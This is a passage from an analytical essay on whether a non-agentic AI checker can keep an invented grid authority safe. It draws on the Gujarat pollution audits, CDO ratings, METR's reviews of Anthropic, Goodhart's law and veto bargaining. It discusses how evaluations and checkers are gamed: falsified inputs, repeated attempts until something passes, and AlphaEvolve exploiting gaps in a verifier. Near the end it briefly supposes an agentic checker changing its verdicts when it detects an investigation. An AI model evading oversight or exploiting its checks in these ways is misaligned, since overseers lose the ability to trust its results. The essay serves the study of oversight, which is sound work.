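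Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same measuring technology and standard procedures, so the bias came from the people who used the instruments, or failed to use them. The operator of an AI checker could bias its verdicts in the same way. If AI developers could choose among competing operators, an operator with a reputation for leniency would attract more business, as a lenient auditor did in Gujarat.

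The two cases differ mainly in where someone has to enter a false number. An auditor in Gujarat could write down a false reading of 140 when the limit was 150. The hypothetical authority couldn't falsify a proof checker's verdict this way, because a regulator could rerun the proof. It would have to falsify the checker's inputs instead, for instance by recording a worn cable as sound. The checker would then return a verdict that is correct for the grid described in the records, which differs from the real one.

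If the certified risks of the plans that pass cluster just under the limit of 1 in 10,000, someone may be adjusting the inputs until plans pass. This is weak evidence, because planners who honestly cut costs as far as the rules allow would produce the same pattern. Duflo and colleagues needed independent measurements to resolve the same ambiguity.

### Credit ratings that went beyond the model

In the credit-rating industry, people changed the result of a computer model, rather than misreporting measurements as they did in Gujarat. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is an investment that pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it is the safest and can receive the best rating, AAA. The issuer wants this tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on AAA debt. The issuer also typically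 pays the agency to rate the CDO.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the size of the AAA tranche that a top agency approved for each of 916 CDOs with the size its own main model implied. The agency frequently approved a larger tranche than the model implied. In a made-up example, the model supports a AAA rating for £70 million of a £100 million CDO, and the agency approves £80 million.

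Griffin and Tang found that the likely explanations did not account well for the adjustments. The adjustments were larger where the model implied a smaller AAA tranche, as one would expect if people were working towards a size that issuers would accept. An adjustment could be reasonable if the analysts knew something that the model left out, but CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so any such knowledge doesn't seem to have been good.

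The agency also relaxed its threshold. Before April 2007, about 91 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche deserved a BBB.

This is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat trial, because nobody assigned the adjustments at random. Analysts might have made larger adjustments to unusual CDOs, and those CDOs might have done worst in the financial crisis anyway. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, offer closer evidence on the role of incentives by comparing two departments of one agency that used the same model. The ratings department assessed new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards under different financial incentives. The ratings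 department used more favourable assumptions. If it had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about 20 per cent of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the main criteria.

The differences persisted after Griffin and Tang accounted for changes in the underlying assets, the 2007 market collapse and long gaps between reports. CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

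The agency's model resembles a non-agentic checker more closely than an auditor does. It calculated an answer from its inputs and had no stake in the result, but the agency could get the answer it wanted by changing the inputs, relaxing the standard or adding an adjustment afterwards. The resemblance is weakest for adjustments, because rating committees were allowed to use their judgement, whereas a strict checking regime would block any plan without a certificate, so an adjustment would require an open override. A proof would not have stopped the agency from changing the inputs or relaxing the standard. For example, if a proof had correctly certified that a tranche met the AA standard, the agency could still have relaxed its standard and labelled the tranche AAA.

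### Interests without a group goal

Both cases show that incentives can influence a passive instrument's output. In one sense, the Gujarat result supports the conclusion that the audit firms and the rating agency had goals, because the same firms reported differently when the link between their reports and their income changed, much as the invented board moved its threshold when the government changed its fee.

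But a firm's employees could produce this result without the firm having a goal of its own. An auditor who wants to keep a job has more reason to please a client who can switch to another firm than one who cannot. Duflo and colleagues observed what firms reported but not who in each firm decided what to report or why.

The rating agency is an even less convincing group agent. Two of its departments held different views about the same CDOs, and the agency kept issuing ratings based on the more favourable view. This looks more like Cyert and March's coalition of departments than a single mind with a settled belief about risk. A defender of group agency could reply that the agency used the favourable assumptions exactly where they brought in business. Neither study tested whether the adjustments continue when no one at the agency can gain personally, which might distinguish between these accounts.

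Someone designing a checking regime may not urgently need to settle whether an institution and its checker form a goal-directed system. Randomly assigning auditors to clients removes the reason to please a client, whether that reason is the individual auditor's or the firm's.

### An evaluator that depends on the developer's information

AI companies already use a form of outside checking, although the checkers are people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend.

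In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the choice of material affected their judgement, and here more material made it less favourable. That doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better, since a company can have security reasons for keeping such details private.

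Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments didn't change their conclusions. But if a developer with this right blocked every unfavourable review, readers would see only favourable ones, even if every reviewer had been honest.

The terms changed while METR was finishing this work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees, and wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto this team's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Some other evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

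In November 2026, METR reviewed a different section of the same risk report, on AI that automates AI research, with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so we can't attribute this disagreement to the better access.

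Redactions also limited what readers could check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's warning that its accompanying report omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

METR's staff can notice that something is missing and ask for it, whereas a proof checker would accept an incomplete world model. The people who supply that model therefore have even more influence over the result.

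### Remedies that researchers have tested

Duflo and colleagues tested independent payment, random assignment, back-checks and pay for accuracy only as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still accept money from the plant if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

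There is some non-randomised evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the scheme when accuracy pay began, but not at other plants. Late in the second year, when the researchers extended back-checks to plants outside the scheme, firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at those plants. Duflo and colleagues think the firms had realised that back-checks could happen there too. They tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They followed it for only two years, so they couldn't rule out eventual collusion between back-checkers and auditors.

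Gujarat's older safeguards, recertification and limits on repeat business, were in force throughout, yet false reports were common. A law that only requires an operator to be qualified and to rotate its auditors might do just as little to prevent them.

METR's current arrangement with Anthropic includes some of the tested measures. Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it model access and computing credits. But the companies choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, rather than having them assigned at random. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may therefore have a reason to be agreeable even if it takes no fee.

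Back-checks would be harder to apply to an AI checker than to a factory. A college could measure a factory's pollution ten days after the auditor did. If the hypothetical authority runs one plan a month, each with a blackout risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected wait for a blackout would be over 800 years, so the record of blackouts would provide very little evidence about whether the certified risk was correct. An outside team would have to check things it can measure sooner, such as the condition of a random fifth of the cables, or the load on each line compared with the forecast.

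Any pay for accuracy would also have to be consistent with the rule of consequence-invariant training. The authority could safely pay a bonus to the engineers who record the condition of the cables, as long as the bonus did not affect the choice or training of the predictor.

In these studies, by contrast, published logs of changes to the specification and threshold are only a proposal. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about AI risk should be published, because safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a partial example, with sections on updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter or looser, so a useful log would give the old wording, the new wording and the reason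 for the change.

For a checker, the log could also record how each change affects verdicts. An outsider could rerun a frozen checker on last year's plans under the old and new settings and count how many verdicts changed. Nobody can do this reliably with a human auditor, who will remember the first answer. If a new definition of "blackout" let through 150 plans that the old one had blocked, the authority would have to explain why. The log wouldn't show a worn cable that nobody had recorded, so it would need to be paired with back-checks.

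Somebody with power over the authority would also have to read the log and respond. Duflo and colleagues found that more accurate audits led to cleaner water mainly at the plants most likely to face severe penalties. If ministers never objected to a looser threshold, publishing it might only show the planners how much more risk they could take.

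## Whether checking still differs from optimising inside a selection process

Planners who know how much risk the checker tolerates can write plans that take all the risk it allows. The checker then affects plans before anyone submits them, although it only returns verdicts. Proposers produce candidates, the checker rejects some, and someone picks one of the rest, an arrangement computer scientists call generate-and-test. The whole arrangement searches for a good candidate, even though the checker doesn't.

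The post *Selection vs Control*, which responds to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, describes a filter as the most basic selection process. A filter can't optimise much by itself because it runs only once. Natural selection is far more powerful because the survivors reproduce and their offspring face the filter again. How much a checker contributes to a search therefore depends on what people build around it.

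*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* uses a story to argue that optimisation can arise around a component that has no goals. Someone asks a language model, which has no wants or memory, how to get a lot of paperclips. The model answers with a short program that would ask the model for ideas, ask it for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. If the user ran this program, a powerful optimiser could form around the unchanged model. A checker can't suggest such a program because it returns only verdicts, but the invented grid authority already runs a similar loop every month when it collects plans, tests them and carries out the one with the highest fee.

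### How much the checker and the board each select

*Measuring Optimization Power* measures selection by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, expressed as log₂(1/share) bits. If half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, the process scores one bit, and if a quarter are, it scores two. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline for what would happen without selection. These bits measure how far a process narrows the range of outcomes, whereas the earlier scores measure how well a goal predicts behaviour.

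For the invented authority, the natural baseline is to run one of the planners' plans at random. The checker passes 200 of the 1,000 plans, which amounts to log₂(1,000/200) = log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of selection.

The board then picks the plan with the highest fee. If these 200 plans were the only ones possible, this would be log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. But they are a sample of the plans that the planners might have written, and the best of a sample is sometimes nothing special. The usual formula for picking the best of n allows for this:

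selection = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible passing plans that earn a lower fee than a given plan. Compared with a random pick, picking the best of n multiplies the chance of choosing a plan at position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor. For n = 200, it gives 5.30 − 0.995 = 4.30 in natural logarithms, or 6.2 bits after dividing by ln 2. The whole process therefore selects by about 8.5 bits, nearly three quarters of which come from the board.

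Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is accurate if the candidates are independent draws from one source, no two of them tie, and repeats are unlikely. If the source can produce only two equally likely answers, choosing the best of a million draws provides at most one bit of selection. For 200 draws, their results guarantee that the formula is at most about 0.14 bits too high if no plan has more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of appearing in any one draw. AI planners with similar training might submit dozens of nearly identical plans, in which case the board's choice would provide less selection than the formula's 6.2 bits.

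The threshold determines how the selection divides between the checker and the board.

| Arrangement at the invented authority | Bits from the checker, towards low certified risk | Bits from the board, towards a high fee |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 plans pass | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 200 pass | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 pass | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| The checker ranks all 1,000 and the safest runs | 8.5 | 0 |

The total amount of selection hardly changes, because one plan in 1,000 runs each time. If the board loosens the threshold so that 400 plans pass, about one bit of selection shifts from favouring safety to favouring fees. If the checker ranks the plans by safety and the board always runs the safest, the board no longer chooses anything, and the pair works like the chess-move classifier and the person who plays its top move.

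But bits measure how hard a result is to find rather than how good it is, as *How to measure optimisation power* points out. The board's 6.2 bits might save consumers a few thousand pounds, while the checker's 2.3 bits might prevent a blackout. The calculation does show that a process can select strongly for fees even though fees don't affect its checker's verdicts.

### When selection finds the gaps

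The checker measures certified risk, but people care about actual risk. According to Goodhart's law, statistical relationships tend to break down once people use them for control. A low certified risk may be good evidence that a plan picked at random has low actual risk, but much weaker evidence for a plan chosen for having the lowest certified risk among 1,000.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases in which some measure exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. A pass-or-fail checker that becomes increasingly strict does the same thing, so in this model, at least, checking differs from optimising only in degree.

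Whether stricter selection backfires depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak if the gap follows a normal distribution, where very large errors are rare. If large errors are more common, as in a power-law distribution, selecting too strictly can make the real result worse. In such cases, even a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal shouldn't be used to pick fewer than about the top 14 per cent of candidates. The invented checker passes 20 per cent, which is within this limit. If the checker ranked the plans instead and the board ran only the safest, the selection would be far stricter than this limit allows, which is a reason to have checkers only pass or fail plans.

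The board's choice can still favour plans that the checker passed by mistake. Suppose two of the 200 plans that pass save money by overloading a type of cable that the world model describes wrongly, and are the two cheapest as a result. A board that picked at random would run one of them 1 per cent of the time, but a board that picks the plan with the highest fee is certain to run one. The checker's error rate on typical plans is therefore a poor guide to whether it was wrong about the plan the board runs.

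The board could reduce this danger by selecting less strongly for fees. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. If the board picked at random from the 20 plans with the highest fees, it would have a 10 per cent chance of running a flawed plan. Its selection for fees would fall from 6.2 bits to 3.3, so it would also give up some savings.

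*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways in which Goodhart's law can operate. Some candidates win because their estimates were lucky, and statisticians can largely correct for this by discounting extreme scores. Errors are harder to anticipate when selection reaches candidates unlike any seen before, because the measure may fail abruptly there. A world model tested on ordinary grid plans might be badly wrong about a plan that switches off half the substations at night.

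Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If an unsafe plan has a 1 per cent chance of passing and planners submit 100 independent variations of it, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with AI-written programs, using the ordinary tests from a coding benchmark as the checker and a larger set of hidden tests to find out which programs worked. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. Trying again until something passes doesn't make passing programs more reliable, so some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by a strong one, however many attempts they made. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

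Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception because they never accept a false proof. For the grid, that exception doesn't cover errors in the world model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a verifier's errors before deciding how much to rely on it. This seems sensible for a grid operator too, though rare blackouts are much harder to measure than failed programs.

Selection becomes even stronger if the proposers learn from the verdicts. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a loop in which an AI generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and developers retrain the AI on the accepted ones. In the simplest version, each round multiplies the odds that the AI produces an accepted kind of candidate rather than another kind. If the odds double each month, a style of plan that passes will become 1,024 times more common relative to other styles in ten months.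 Developers can prevent runaway growth by also keeping the AI close to a fixed starting distribution, so that the influence of old successes fades.

In the same model, a checker with a constant error rate can become less useful over time. Suppose the invented checker passes every sound plan and 1 per cent of unsound ones. In the first year, 200 of the 1,000 plans each month contain a sound new way to save money and 800 are unsound, so the checker passes 200 good ideas and about eight bad ones. Years later, planners have found nearly all the sound ideas. If only five plans a month contain a new one and 800 are still unsound, the checker passes five good new ideas and about eight bad ones. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

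Mathematicians have seen selection favour candidates that exploit weaknesses in a checker. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. When a verifier tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the system sometimes produced programs that scored well because of the gaps between those points, without solving the problem. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the checking code fixes what counts as success while the proposals vary freely, so mathematicians have to make sure that the scores reflect what they intend.

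None of this gives the checker a goal. The proposers needn't intend to deceive anyone either, because a planner that keeps whatever passes will drift towards plans with flaws the checker misses, even if it has no representation of those flaws.

### How far a power to refuse can steer

Refusals also influence planners in the way the operator intends, because planners gain nothing from a plan that never runs. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) offers a way to estimate the size of this influence. In its model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget. Voters can accept it or fall back on the status quo, but can't propose alternatives.

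We can apply the model to the invented grid by placing plans on a line according to how hard they run the cables. The status quo is 2, the authority's ideal is 6, and the only planner's ideal is 12. The authority judges plans only by their distance from 6, so it accepts anything up to 10, which is as far from 6 as the status quo is. The planner therefore proposes 10. If the authority's ideal were 5, it would accept nothing above 8, and the planner would propose 8.

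The power to refuse moves the outcome from 12 to 10, but the authority is no better off than it was under the old plan. How much this power helps the authority depends on the status quo. If the status quo were 0 and the authority's ideal were 6, the authority would accept even 12, and the planner would get everything it wanted. If the authority prepared a better fallback plan at 4, the planner could get only 8. Romer and Rosenthal proved the general result that a worse status quo lets the proposer obtain more. They also found that voters can be better off if an official may levy some tax without their approval, because they then don't have to choose between a huge budget and none at all.

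A checker can make refusal more powerful. Suppose the authority writes a specification that rejects everything above 6. The planner's best proposal is then 6, which is what the authority wants. A board deciding case by case would find it harder to hold this limit, because it would rather accept a plan at 9 than stay at 2. The planner would know this and propose 9 or more. A checker has no preference between 9 and 2, so it would still reject 9.

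In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a similar arrangement, in which a principal decides in advance which projects an agent may choose from. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) likewise find that someone who can commit to a rule will reject some proposals that would benefit both sides, to encourage better ones. The drawback is that the authority stays at 2 if the planner has a plan at 7 and nothing closer to 6. The commitment also fails if the board can rewrite the specification that afternoon.

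If the rule excludes only harmful plans, most of the benefit may go to the proposer. Ali and colleagues give an example with eight possible policies, each worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the person who must approve it. If the proposer always offers its favourite among those that benefit both, it gains 1.47 on average and the approver gains 0.53. If it lets chance pick the policy instead, it gains 0.90 and the approver gains 1.03. Even a checker that removed every harmful plan would therefore leave the choice among harmless ones to someone else.

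People with a veto can also bargain. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* analyses how American presidents use vetoes and threats to win concessions from Congress. A non-agentic checker can't do this, because it would have to reject one plan to get a better one later. Its operator can, by threatening to tighten the threshold. The operator can also benefit when proposers are unsure what will be rejected. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) models a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will veto, and who may therefore offer a wide menu from which the other side often gets its first choice. Publishing the exact threshold removes some of this uncertainty, though auditors may need to know the threshold.

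A planner might also gain influence by controlling what the authority knows. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) find in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* that a proposer benefits from revealing only part of the information when the two sides disagree enough. A checker protects the authority against this only if the checker gets its data from a source other than the planners.

### What a passive checker still offers

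The hypothetical authority as a whole is close to an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, since its board searches explicit options for the one that scores best on a written fee schedule. The same would be true if the checker were an agent, so it is fair to ask what making the checker non-agentic achieves.

The main advantage of a non-agentic checker is that it has no strategy of its own. Selection may find its mistakes, but the checker won't rearrange them to defeat whoever tries to correct them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* accepts part of this point. In its story's true ending, the user reads the suggested program and decides not to run it. That decision would have been harder if an agent had been trying to get the program run.

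This advantage mostly holds even if the operator has bad motives. The operator can give a frozen checker false data, but that doesn't give the checker a plan. But the operator could train several replacements and keep whichever one approved the most profitable plans, which would break the rule of consequence-invariant training. The guarantees about the predictor therefore hold only if someone independent of the operator supervises how it chooses new versions.

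Another benefit is that people can inspect many of the goals, since the specification and the fee schedule are written documents. A dishonest board could hide its reasons and refuse visitors, but the authority can't operate without a specification, so a court could order the board to hand it over. Even then, no document would record everything the process selects for. The fee and an error in the world model led the process to favour plans that overload the cables the model describes wrongly, though nobody at the authority wrote a rule favouring this. Inspectors would have to study which plans win as well as the rules for choosing them.

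The safe default is that a rejected plan doesn't run, but a bad operator can undermine it. The operator can override the rejection, or neglect its fallback plan until rejecting every plan looks worse than accepting a dangerous one. The default would survive if another body controlled the equipment and accepted only plans with valid certificates, and if the law required a tested fallback. Without such arrangements, the default seems to depend almost entirely on the operator's goodwill.

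Separate parts are also easier to replace. The government could change the fee without retraining the checker, or commission a new storm model without dismissing the board. If one AI system wrote the plans, judged them and chose the winner, correcting any of these functions might alter the others. But a bad operator can just as easily install a less strict specification. Replaceable parts improve safety only if someone other than the operator can replace them, or at least block a replacement. Paying auditors independently and logging every change would help that person notice when to step in.

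A passive checker is also useful in an investigation. After a blackout, investigators could rerun the hypothetical authority's checker on corrected records. If a plan that originally passed now failed, they would have good evidence that the records were at fault. The comparison would be much less reliable if the checker had aims of its own, because it might change its verdicts if it detected an investigation.
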